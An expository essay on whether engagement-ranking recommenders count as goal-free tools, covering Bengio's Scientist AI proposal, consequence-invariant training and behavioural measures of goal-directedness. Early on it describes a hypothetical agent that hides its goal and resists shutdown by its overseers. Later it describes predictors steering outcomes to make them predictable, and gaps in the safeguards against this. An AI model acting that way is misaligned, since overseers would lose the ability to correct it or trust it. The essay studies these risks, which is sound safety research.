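# Whether engagement-optimized recommender and ranking systems count as goal-free tools

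## The argument that AI without goals is safe, and why recommenders test it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a person, such as posts in a social media feed, the next video, search results or advertisements. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, defines the task as producing a ranked list for one user at one moment, given the available items and the record of past interactions between users and items. Some recommenders are meant to lead to a transaction, such as a purchase or a booking. Others, which Sun calls content-oriented, are meant to lead to consumption, and their operators judge them largely by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits.

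Engineers build recommender and ranking systems largely out of statistical predictors. A video site estimates how likely someone is to click much as a weather model estimates the chance of rain, and few people would say a weather model has a goal. But companies also adjust the whole system to increase figures such as time spent, which can make it look very much like something with a purpose. Whether these systems have goals matters to AI safety because one proposal for safe advanced AI relies on the claim that a system without goals cannot, by itself, take control away from people.

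### Three conditions for losing control

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and a dozen co-authors make the proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry about AI agents, which observe their surroundings and act in them to achieve goals. They divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. Affordances are the range of actions through which a system can affect the world; a person with locked-in syndrome, in their example, may be very intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness is, roughly, a drive towards some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's drive towards winning over losing.

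One of their scenarios shows how the three properties work together. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running, so an agent with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. If it is weaker than the people who oversee it, its best plan may be to hide its goal until it can resist them. This requires a goal to protect, enough intelligence to devise the plan, and some way of acting on it, if only by talking to its operators. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a system needs all three properties to pose dangers of this kind, and that removing any one would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss of control.

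They build on earlier formulations by David Krueger, in *Invited Talk 4* (2024) at a workshop on trustworthy agents, and by the physicist Max Tegmark, in remarks at a conference in February 2025. *Scientist AI*, an unsigned set of notes on Bengio's 2025 lectures, lists Krueger's three elements as intelligence, affordances and "self", which covers internal goals and intentions. In this account, any two are safe together, but all three are dangerous. The same notes complicate this slightly by warning that even a small affordance can make an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) dangerous if it is agentic.

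Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, argued that progress in capability is very unlikely to stop, which leaves an AI's goals as the place where technical work can change the outcome. He and his colleagues therefore propose a design called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes in a question or a situation and returns a probability. The predictor's training objective, the number that training pushes up or down by adjusting the model, depends on how well the model explains the data. They hold that nothing in this objective gives the model a stake in how the world turns out. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast 80,000 Hours in May 2026, compared it to a weather-forecasting model, which does not care what the weather is. A predictor could still be useful, for instance as a filter that estimates whether another AI's proposed action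 would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

Because agency comes in degrees, Bengio and colleagues restrict two of its pillars. Scientist AI is to have no goals and to do nothing except compute answers. They also acknowledge that a prediction can change the thing it predicts, as when an election forecast shifts votes, so they want to ask the model about an imagined world in which its answers have no effect. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), bases its case for safety on consequence-invariance, the condition that training never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its deployed outputs.

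They also don't claim that a predictor must stay a predictor. A user could turn it into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. Code that does this is called a scaffold. In the 2026 interview, Bengio said he now wants to build agents from the predictor deliberately, by asking it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The answers yield a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system has observed. He expects the safety guarantees to still hold for these agents, which is a stronger claim than the original one about a system that never acts.

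Part of the support for the three-condition claim is Bengio's observation, in his 2025 talk, that all of the loss-of-control scenarios involve agentic AI. This is some evidence, but it covers only the scenarios people have written down, and people who were looking for rogue agents had little reason to write down one that needs no agent.

### Tools and agents

The idea that AI could be useful without having goals predates Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. A reader reposted one part of it as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In that part, Karnofsky complained that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His main example of a tool was Google Maps.

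Google Maps compares several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) to the program's actions, as to any set of actions. But he argued that no single quantity drives its operations, so it has no reason to trick anybody.

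Karnofsky illustrated the contrast with two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. The tool then reports to a person what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well, while the agent carries out A. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the second step and write the tool version, which he considered harmless.

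Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he renamed the tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", a label that stresses how much planning they would still do. Readers raised other objections. A systems administrator, commenting on Karnofsky's post, said that office automation usually starts with a program that answers a question, and that once the program proves reliable, people let it act with as little human input as possible. Another commenter noted that people might follow a big, complicated plan from a tool without really understanding it, in which case the human who carries it out would be a weak check. In *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a later forum discussion, someone argued that Google Maps does have a goal, though a very dull one, which is to arrange the pixels on the screen to show the shortest route. On this view,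 all states of the world that leave those pixels the same satisfy the goal equally well.

Karnofsky listed Google Search next to Google Maps as software that works in essentially the same way, so his examples of tools included a ranking system from the start. Many recommenders fit the category less well than Maps does. A driver who asks for a route has chosen the destination, can compare alternatives and does the driving, so displaying the route and acting on it are separate steps with a person in between. Someone who opens a social media feed has usually asked for nothing in particular, sees no scores, and reads what is at the top. The action under evaluation is "put this post first", and displaying the post carries it out, which makes Karnofsky's two endings, summarise and execute, hard to tell apart.

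### How a feed works

In outline, a feed goes through four steps each time someone opens it.

1. **Gather candidates.** From everything it could show, the system picks a set of posts small enough to examine closely, for example recent posts from accounts the person follows.
2. **Predict engagement.** A trained model, the engagement predictor, estimates how likely this person is to like each candidate, reply to it or keep watching.
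3. **Score.** A ranking formula combines the estimates into one number per post and puts the highest first.
4. **Show and log.** The app displays the posts in that order and records what the person does. The records then serve as training data for the next version of the predictor.

In a simplified feed with two posts, the engagement predictor gives post A a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply from one reader. It gives post B a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.08 chance of a reply. If the ranking formula adds the two chances, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.13, so A ranks first. A formula that gives replies more weight can put B first without changing the predictions. The choice of formula affects what readers do. If the predictions are right and a thousand similar readers each see only the top post, showing them A brings about 200 likes and 10 replies, while showing them B brings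 about 50 likes and 80 replies.

The predictor's training objective does not depend on that choice. A common objective is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the reader likes post A, the forecast of 0.20 gives a loss of −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the reader does not, the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. Over many readers, the average loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true rate, so predicting many likes does not in itself lower the loss.

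In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system takes actions and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. The toy feed has a policy in the plain sense that it turns what it has recorded about a reader into an order of posts, but that policy follows from the predictor and the formula, not from reinforcement learning. An operator could instead give a reward of 1 for every reply and let training find whatever ordering produces the most replies over days or weeks.

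Likes and replies are also proxy metrics, which are measurable substitutes for something operators cannot record directly, such as whether the reader was glad to have seen the post. Sun argues that by ignoring human factors the field has built sophisticated algorithms that optimise proxies instead of what users gain, and that a dataset records what a person interacted with but not why. A log that only counts replies does not distinguish an angry reply to post B from a grateful one.

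Sun raises a second problem, which bears more directly on goals. The accuracy scores that researchers compute on old data correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the results of live experiments, in which a platform shows different versions of a system to randomly chosen users. A system that predicts engagement well therefore may not increase it, and a company can train the predictor for accuracy while choosing between versions of the whole system by how much engagement they produce.

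### The fork

The toy feed resembles Bengio's recipe for making an agent out of a predictor. In the recipe, the scaffold gets the probability that each possible action would achieve a goal, and picks an action accordingly. In the feed, the surrounding code gets the probabilities that each post would draw a like or a reply, and shows the post with the highest total. However, a feed picks from a list of posts, while a general agent could pick from a far wider range of actions, and Bengio wants mathematical guarantees that an ordinary feed lacks. The resemblance does not settle whether the feed has a goal, but it does make the feed a working example of the construction whose safety is in dispute.

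Recommenders cannot test the whole three-condition argument because they are narrow systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that an agent with narrow abilities might be safe to operate if the limits make the risk of losing control small enough. So the fact that operators have not lost control of their feeds is weak evidence about whether feeds have goals. Recommenders can still test the term "goal-free", and the safety argument faces a problem whether or not they count as goal-free.

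If recommenders are goal-free, then a system without goals can still steer people on a large scale, because the order of a feed affects what its users read and what they do next. The absence of goals might rule out an AI that schemes against its operators, but it would not rule out slower harms. One such harm is what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their own institutions without any rogue agent.

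If instead recommenders are not goal-free, a system can look like a plain predictor and still have goals, so inspecting the predictor is not enough to show that the whole system has none. Anyone who claims that their AI is goal-free would then have to say whether a recommender's goal comes from the trained model, the ranking formula or the process that updates them, and show that the same part of their own design does not introduce one.

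## Defining goals by how a system is trained

Deciding which part of a recommender, if any, introduces a goal requires a definition of a goal. Bengio's group looks for goals in what training rewards and what it leaves undecided. The group published a short definition in 2025 and a much stricter condition in 2026. An engagement predictor can pass the test in the 2025 definition even if the company that trained it violated the 2026 condition.

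### Breaking a symmetry

Bengio and colleagues start from decision theory, where a rational agent acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and chooses whatever best satisfies those preferences on average. Because real agents do this only approximately, Bengio and colleagues loosen the definition but keep the idea that agency is about choice. They call an agent goal-directed if it "breaks an a priori symmetry", meaning that it prefers one possible outcome over another when nothing else separates the two.

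The symmetry is between a goal and its opposite. A programmer could write a chess program that tries to win or one that tries to lose, and nothing about the board determines which to write. The programmer's choice is arbitrary in the sense that the opposite was equally available. Bengio and colleagues add that a system needs a persistent state to keep track of this choice while pursuing it. This is one reason they want Scientist AI to treat each question with no memory of earlier ones. But trained weights also persist from one question to the next, so a lack of memory is only partial protection against the system having goals.

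Evidence can settle a forecast, but not a goal. If 20 out of 100 similar readers liked a post, 0.20 is a sensible estimate for the next reader, whatever the forecaster wants. So Bengio and colleagues hold that a classifier (a model that assigns probabilities to categories) is not goal-directed if its training objective is log likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed. They regard that objective as a natural consequence of making observations. They say a classifier does have a preference if it arbitrarily gives one class twice as much weight as another.

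### Counting one class double

The toy feed can supply numbers for this contrast. Suppose a model predicts whether a reader will like a post, and its engineers count every like double in the loss. If a fraction r of readers like the post and the model's forecast is p, the average loss is

−2r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p).

This is lowest when p = 2r/(1 + r), so a post that 20% of readers like gets a forecast of 0.33, compared with 0.20 under ordinary log loss.

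The formula treats likes and non-likes asymmetrically. If 20% of readers like a post, it gives a like a probability of 0.33. If 80% like it, the formula gives a like 0.89, which leaves 0.11 for the 20% of cases where the reader doesn't like it. Ordinary log loss leads to 0.20 for the less common outcome in both cases.

It is less clear that this is a preference about the world. The double weight penalizes a missed like more than a false alarm, which is a preference between errors. Training on stored records can't change how many of those readers liked the post, and it doesn't reward the model for there being more likes in the world.

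The two kinds of preference become linked when other software acts on the forecasts. In the toy feed, post A scored 0.21 and post B scored 0.13. If the engineers count each reply three times when they train the reply predictor, its forecasts rise from 0.01 to about 0.03 for A and from 0.08 to about 0.21 for B. B now scores 0.26 to A's 0.23, so readers see the post that draws more replies, although the ranking formula has not changed. A weight in the training loss can therefore have the same effect as a weight in the formula, and weighting training clicks by watch time raises the same question.

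Engineers can also undo the distortion by converting the double-counting classifier's forecast p back to the true rate with r = p/(2 − p), which turns 0.33 into 0.20. If a feed applies this correction before ranking, its classifier still has a preference by the 2025 definition, but the feed orders posts as if the classifier had none. Whether the double weight amounts to a goal therefore depends on how much of the surrounding system one includes.

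Bengio and colleagues don't count a language model as goal-directed if its training only fits it to the distribution of human text. Developers typically add goals to the model's weights afterwards, by tuning it on instructions and on human ratings of its answers. But an untuned model can also serve a goal if the prompt describes what an agent wants, because the model then produces what a person with those aims would probably have written.

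### When accuracy rewards steering

A forecaster is a harder case when its forecasts influence events. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so partly by making the world more predictable.

An example with log loss shows how large the incentive to influence outcomes could be. A perfect forecaster has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on a fair coin, but only about 0.33 on a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, because the biased coin is easier to predict. Suppose releasing certain forecasts could turn the fair coin into the biased one. A training process that measured loss on outcomes after release would favour those forecasts, even though every one of them was honest.

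The 2025 proposal guards against this by fixing the training objective in advance. The model adjusts its parameters to fit a static dataset, and nothing in the outside world affects its score. The proposal contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where an agent can raise its reward by changing its environment.

They also want every question to have exactly one correct answer. If several answers score equally well, the objective does not determine which one the model gives, so a hidden preference could. Answers can tie when a question is conditioned on an impossible event. The probability of y given x is the probability of both divided by the probability of x, so if x is impossible, the result is 0/0 and any number fits. Answers can also tie when forecasts are self-fulfilling, so that each of two opposite forecasts would come true if someone released it.

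### What the 2026 rules forbid

The stricter version appears in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by a team led by Bengio. LawZero, the nonprofit that released the paper, presents it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as an answer to the danger that systems optimised for outcomes may quietly become goal-directed without anyone intending it.

The paper's Requirement 3.36 covers three parts of training:

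- the objective;
- the update rule, which turns the objective into changes to the model; and
- the rule for choosing a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at some stage of training.

None of these may contain a signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the consequences of its released answers. The ban applies whether those consequences have already happened, are predicted, or are only what someone wants.

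Suppose a company has two checkpoints with the same loss on its stored data. Under the rule, it may choose one at random or keep the older one. It may not release both and keep the one whose users stay longer, so it can't choose by live experiment. It also may not choose by simulating how long users would stay, because the rule covers predicted consequences too. Keeping the checkpoint that proved more accurate after release would also break the rule, for the reason illustrated by the two coins.

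The double-counting classifier fails a separate requirement, that the Bayesian posterior be the only predictor with the lowest possible loss. The posterior is the set of probabilities obtained by updating a prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data) on the dataset. This classifier's loss is lowest at 0.33 when the evidence supports 0.20, so its training target is not the posterior.

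### Shuffling the futures

People can disagree about whether a feature of a training process is a signal about consequences. The 2026 paper therefore adds a mathematical condition based on rearrangements of possible futures.

Such a rearrangement, written σ, maps possible worlds to one another under two restrictions. It must leave the past unchanged, including the training data, and it must send every set of worlds to a set with the same prior probability. For example, if somebody will toss two fair coins tomorrow, there are four possible futures, each with probability 1/4. One allowed rearrangement reverses the first coin in all of them, so heads-heads swaps with tails-heads, and heads-tails swaps with tails-tails.

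Definition 5.2 calls a predictor Q consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle and every question that it can be asked in both forms,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the predictor gives to y if x is true, and σy is the statement that y becomes after the shuffle. In the coin example, "the first coin lands heads" becomes "the first coin lands tails". An invariant predictor must give both statements the same probability, so each gets 0.5. A predictor that gives heads 0.6 treats the two outcomes differently without any basis in the prior.

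The definition applies the same idea to the training objective J and to the training process ν:

J(Q) = J(σQ)

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

The symbol σQ stands for the predictor that answers each question the way Q answers the shuffled question. The first equation requires the objective to give Q and σQ the same score. In the second, ν is the probability that one training step turns the predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ, which must equal the probability that it turns σQₜ₋₁ into σQₜ. Under Requirement 5.4, Scientist AI's training must have both properties.

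Not every exchange of outcomes is an allowed shuffle. Swapping "it rains tomorrow" with "it stays dry" would also require moving wet streets and open umbrellas, and the rearranged worlds would need the same prior probability as the originals. To guarantee that allowed shuffles exist, the team models each event as the result of its causes plus independent random noise. All noise values are equally likely, so any permutation of future noise is an allowed shuffle.

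The Bayesian posterior passes this test. Each posterior probability is a ratio of two prior probabilities, each the joint probability of some event and the training data. A shuffle changes neither the data nor the prior probabilities, so the ratio stays the same. A useless predictor that assigns 0.5 to everything also passes, so the accuracy requirement has to be separate.

The paper also argues that an objective J that rewards consequences cannot be invariant under shuffles. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ predict equally well, but J gives Q₂ a higher score because releasing it makes some favoured event more likely. Let σ be a shuffle that swaps the favoured event with another of equal prior probability. After the shuffle, releasing Q₁ leads to the favoured event more often than releasing Q₂ does, so J(σQ₂) < J(σQ₁). If J were invariant, each shuffled score would equal the original one, so J(Q₂) would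 be lower than J(Q₁), which contradicts the starting assumption. The paper labels this a claim and supports it with an informal argument, a lower standard than it applies to its theorems.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

Example 5.6 in the paper tests the definition on a number z that changes over time and responds to released forecasts. In a simplified version, z starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, the predictor releases a probability q that z will move up, and z then moves up with probability q.

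Every possible forecast is accurate in this world, so accuracy doesn't limit which forecasts the predictor releases. It could move z to 3 and keep it nearby by forecasting 0.9 whenever z is below 3 and 0.1 whenever z is above 3. Anyone who checked the forecasts against the record would find them perfectly calibrated.

Invariance does limit a predictor's forecasts. One shuffle produces a mirror image by exchanging every move up for a move down and every forecast q for 1 − q. It turns "up from 1" into "down from −1", so an invariant predictor must give these the same probability. Its forecasts of "up" at 1 and at −1 must therefore add up to 1.

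| | Steering to 3 | Steering to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of "up" at z = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Forecast of "up" at z = −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum (invariance requires 1) | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The predictor has to push upwards from both 1 and −1 to reach 3, which breaks the rule. Any other nonzero target also fails, because a pull towards a point requires an equal pull towards its mirror image on the other side of zero.

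Zero is its own mirror image, so the symmetry argument gives no protection if zero is the harmful outcome. A predictor that pushes the number down when it is positive and up when it is negative satisfies the equation at every position, and it can hold the number near zero for as long as it runs. The team acknowledges this gap.

An invariant predictor could also push the number away from zero until it reaches 3 or −3, and then hold it there. Each side would be equally likely, so the chance of ending near 3 could not exceed one half. But if the harm were moving far from zero in either direction, the predictor could make it almost certain. The team notes that protection grows with the number of separate counterparts that shuffles can provide for an event, but does not analyse how strong this effect is.

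A follow-up example provides more counterparts by placing the number on a circle of K positions and adding a random offset at the start. Shuffles can then exchange any position for any other, so an invariant predictor has to give the same forecast at every position and can't steer the number to a particular one. With 12 positions, the number's chance of being at any one of them stays at 1/12.

Both examples depend on the prior. The mirror argument works because the prior treats all possible releases as equally likely, so exchanging q for 1 − q is an allowed shuffle. In a footnote, the team considers a prior that is already certain of one self-consistent set of forecasts. The predictor that releases those forecasts would then match the posterior exactly and count as invariant. In the simplified walk, such a prior could favour the forecasts that steer to 3. The team concludes that any definition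 the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way.

The outcomes that matter in a feed may have few usable counterparts. Suppose 20 out of 100 equally likely noise values produce a click. A shuffle can swap those 20 values with 20 of the others, but the second group may not correspond to anything a person could name. The definition compares only questions that the predictor can be asked, so it may be of little use for assessing a preference for clicks, even where the noise is perfectly symmetrical.

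### Predicting effects without being selected for them

A consequence-invariant predictor can still account for the effects of its own forecasts. Suppose a city publishes the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the number is high, so that publishing q makes the true chance 0.8 − 0.6q. A forecast of 0.8 would be wrong because it would lower the chance to 0.32, while a forecast of 0.5 would still be correct after drivers saw it, because the true chance would be 0.5.

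The 2026 paper writes this condition as

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

where Q̃ is the released forecast and "do" means setting it to q from outside, as an experimenter would set a dial. The predictor has to be able to answer questions of this form, including questions about whether a release would cause harm. The team's rules only forbid using the answers as marks for or against the predictor during training.

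Sometimes several forecasts satisfy the equation, as they all do in the random walk. The team has the scaffold choose between them, and it must follow explicit criteria that people have audited, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. The scaffold may therefore select an answer for its consequences after training is over, and the team accepts that the complete system may be agentic even if the predictor is not. A feed's ranking formula plays the same role as the scaffold, so an invariant engagement predictor would be very little evidence about whether the feed as a whole has a goal.

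The rules also allow a later training run to learn from what happened. If the city publishes 0.5 and the bridge stays clear, the city may add both facts to the next model's dataset as ordinary observations, but it may not use them as a reward in the current run or keep the current model because the bridge stayed clear.

The same record can serve either purpose. A log showing that a thousand readers of post B wrote 80 replies is evidence about how people respond to posts like B, and the 2026 rules allow a new predictor to learn from it. A manager could also use the log to decide to keep the version of the feed that showed those readers B, which the rules forbid. The log looks the same in both cases, so an auditor would need to know what the company did with it.

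### Checking the condition

Bengio's team concedes that invariance is hard to test or certify by questioning a finished model. An outside examiner would have to know which futures the prior treats as equivalent and find questions that describe them. The team prefers to write an objective that is invariant by construction, but concedes that it may eventually want a more relaxed condition.

One sketch splits the objective into two parts. The first fits explanations to past data. The second trains predictions about the future while holding those explanations fixed with a stop-gradient, a standard device that prevents errors in one part of a model from changing another. This keeps the model from adopting an explanation of the past because of what it implies about the future. The team has not yet analysed whether the construction satisfies the formal definition.

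The exact relationship between the two requirements is also unresolved, and the team lists it as a question for future work. The argument about Q₁ and Q₂ shows that an objective that rewards consequences is not invariant, but it doesn't show that training without such a reward must be invariant. For example, a software quirk that made every forecast of "up" slightly too high would break the symmetry without any such reward. A separate safety bound deals with predictors that become dangerous by accident.

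A system can also fail the condition without having a goal. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Bengio presented the design's key requirements as sufficient for non-agentic predictions, which leaves room for harmless systems that don't meet them. For example, a company that runs one live comparison between two nearly identical checkpoints and keeps the winner has broken Requirement 3.36. But a single choice between two models carries at most one bit of information, which is hardly enough to give a system a goal. Thousands of choices in the same direction could contribute much more to forming one.

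A definition based on training can also classify identical models differently. Two companies could start with the same pair of checkpoints and keep the same one, the first because it had the lower loss on stored data and the second because it held users longer in a live test. Only the second company would have broken the rule. The two models would have the same weights and produce the same forecasts, so inspecting them could not reveal which company had used which criterion.

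## Defining goals by how a system behaves

Tests based on behaviour treat those two models alike, because the result depends on what the system does, or would do if circumstances changed, and not on how it was trained.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the best-known test of this kind, the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as allowing an observer to attribute goals and beliefs to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. A person playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can predict many of its moves by assuming it is trying to win. The observer doesn't have to look inside the program or decide whether it is conscious.

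Dennett's approach treats goals as one level of explanation among several. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), people explain a system by its goals when it is too complicated to explain by its physics or its design. An engineer who has read the toy feed's ranking formula can work out the order of posts from the scores, and gains nothing by assuming a goal. Someone who sees the same feed but not the formula may predict it better by assuming that its goal is to get likes.

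### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues quantified the intentional stance with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a guess about what the system is trying to maximise, written as a utility function U. Because the guess might be wrong and the system might be bad at pursuing U, they consider every level of success the system could have. For each level, they use the most random (highest-entropy) way of choosing that would still achieve that level on average, so that they assume nothing about the system except its goal and its skill.

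MEG is the margin by which the best of these rules beats blind guessing at predicting the system's actual choices:

MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the option the system chose, x is the information it had, and n is the number of options. The rule π* gives each option a probability, and the maximum runs over all rules built from U. The sum covers every decision in the task, and E is the average over what the system actually does. If the logarithms are to base 2, the result is in bits.

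For a single decision, the rules assign each option a probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β stands for skill. A β of zero means choosing at random, and a very large β means almost always choosing the best option.

Suppose the toy feed can show only one post, either A, which scores 0.21, or B, which scores 0.13. We guess that its goal is to show the highest-scoring post.

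- If the feed always shows A, the best-fitting rule gives A a probability of 1. Its logarithm is 0, compared with −1 for a coin flip, so MEG is 1 bit.
- If the feed shows A 80% of the time, the best fit has a β of about 17, which gives A a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72, so MEG is about 0.28 bits.
- If the feed chooses at random, no rule beats a coin flip, and MEG is 0.

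MacDermott and colleagues did the same calculation for a mouse that can turn towards or away from a piece of cheese. They used natural logarithms, so their values are 0.69 for a mouse that always turns towards the cheese and 0.19 for one that does so 80% of the time.

Multiplying every score by ten does not change MEG, because a β one tenth as large makes the same predictions. Adding options raises its maximum, because a consistent choice among more options is harder to attribute to chance. A feed that picks one post from 1,000 can reach about 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random.

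The measure also doesn't distinguish between seeking high scores and avoiding them. A feed that always showed the lower-scored post would get 1 bit too, since β can be negative and "avoids high scores" predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

### Goals outside the system

Finding that a feed is maximally directed at showing the posts it scores highest reveals very little about it. A program that sorts posts alphabetically is just as directed at putting the earliest title first. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a flexible enough choice of utility functions, every deterministic system is maximally directed at its own actions. The pixel-arranging goal that a forum commenter attributed to Google Maps is an example.

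Their remedy is to define the utility over variables that exclude the system's own actions. MEG can differ greatly between a feed's internal score and its readers' likes, which happen outside the system. Suppose a feed always shows the higher-scored post in a pair, and the gap in expected likes is the same for every pair. The feed follows its score perfectly, but its MEG for likes depends on how often the higher-scored post is the one readers would like more. MEG is 1 bit if this is true of every pair, 0.28 bits if it is true of 80% of pairs, and 0 if it is true of half.

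By this measure, if a feed is better than chance at picking the post with more likes, any improvement to its predictor makes it more directed at likes, even if the company's intentions and the ranking formula don't change. This is odd if a goal is something a designer puts in, but natural if a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour.

An observer can't tell from one pair of posts which outcome a feed pursues. In the toy example, A draws more likes and B draws more replies, so a feed that seeks likes and a feed that avoids replies would both show A. To distinguish them, the observer needs pairs for which the two feeds would show different posts.

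MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for an outcome it can't influence. A weather model scores zero for rain, however accurate it is. An engagement predictor also scores zero for likes as long as nothing uses its forecasts. Once a feed uses those forecasts to choose posts, they affect what readers like, so the proof no longer applies to the predictor.

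If nobody has a clear guess about the goal, one can search over every utility function on a chosen set of outcomes and take the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a recommender suspected of influencing users' preferences in an unknown direction. But the calculation requires running different policies in the system's environment, and observational data alone isn't enough. An outside researcher with only records of what people saw therefore couldn't do it, though a company could run a live experiment.

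A system also gets a lower MEG when its goal is easier to reach. In one experiment in "Measuring Goal-Directedness", a simulated agent crossed a small grid to a goal area while avoiding a cliff. Widening the goal from one square to four reduced MEG for the agent's reward from 37.8 to 18.9, even though its policy was optimal each time. More routes now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. Similarly, if a site's users clicked on almost anything, its feed would get a low MEG for clicks no matter how hard the company had worked to raise them.

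It is also hard to separate means from ends using MEG. Suppose a feed affects advertising revenue only through the time people spend on it. A theorem in the paper then implies that MEG for time spent is at least as high as MEG for revenue. MEG therefore can't be used to tell whether time spent is the feed's goal or a step towards one.

### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. It uses the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe to show that a system can be perfect for producing an outcome by accident. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive.

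A mouse on three squares of ice illustrates the test. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left, so it should choose right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse whose goal is the cheese will start choosing left, given enough trials to learn of the change.

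The formal version separates events, such as which way the mouse goes this time, from mechanisms, which are the rules behind the events. The mouse's decision rule is a mechanism, and so are the chance of slipping and the odds on where the cheese is. A researcher changes one mechanism, lets the system learn, and checks whether its decision rule changes. Two further checks help to interpret the result:

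- To find out whether something is an end or a means, the researcher cuts its link to whatever follows. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so it was only using its position to get cheese.
- To find out whether the system adapts for the sake of its effects, the researcher makes its choices ineffective. A mouse whose choice no longer moves it has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is.

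The first of these checks addresses the problem that arose in measuring MEG for time spent and revenue. A researcher could in principle cut the link between the two, perhaps by paying the site a flat fee, and see whether the system still adapted to what keeps people on the site. The answer still depends on which variables the researcher includes in the model. If the model leaves out revenue, the method will identify time spent as the goal.

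A frozen ranker, one whose predictor and formula no longer change, generally fails this test. Suppose readers get tired of posts like A, and the chance of a like falls from 0.20 to 0.02. The frozen predictor still forecasts 0.20, so A scores 0.21 and ranks first. If the company retrains the predictor on the new records, the forecast falls to 0.02 and A scores 0.03. B, which still scores 0.13, now ranks first. The ranker and its training process, taken together, have adapted to a change in the effects of the ranker's choices.

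Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. They generally don't count a trained policy as an agent once it has stopped learning, but they do count the training process. Similarly, they don't count a thermostat alone as an agent, because if the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room got cold. But designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

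Applying the test to the process can also distinguish the two companies that kept the same checkpoint for different reasons. Suppose users change so that the rejected checkpoint would now hold them longer, while the losses on stored data stay the same. The company that selects by visit length would switch checkpoints, but the one that selects by loss would not. How the companies' processes adapt therefore reveals the difference that matters for consequence-invariant training.

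Some models adapt without retraining. If a model's input includes a reader's last fifty reactions, a run of ignored posts may lower its forecasts for similar posts while its weights stay fixed. The model then passes the test for any changes that show up in its input. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a system which adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate model of the causes behind its data. However, their theorems assume that the system's decisions don't affect its environment. That assumption holds for a classifier working on stored data, but not for a feed whose posts change what readers do next.

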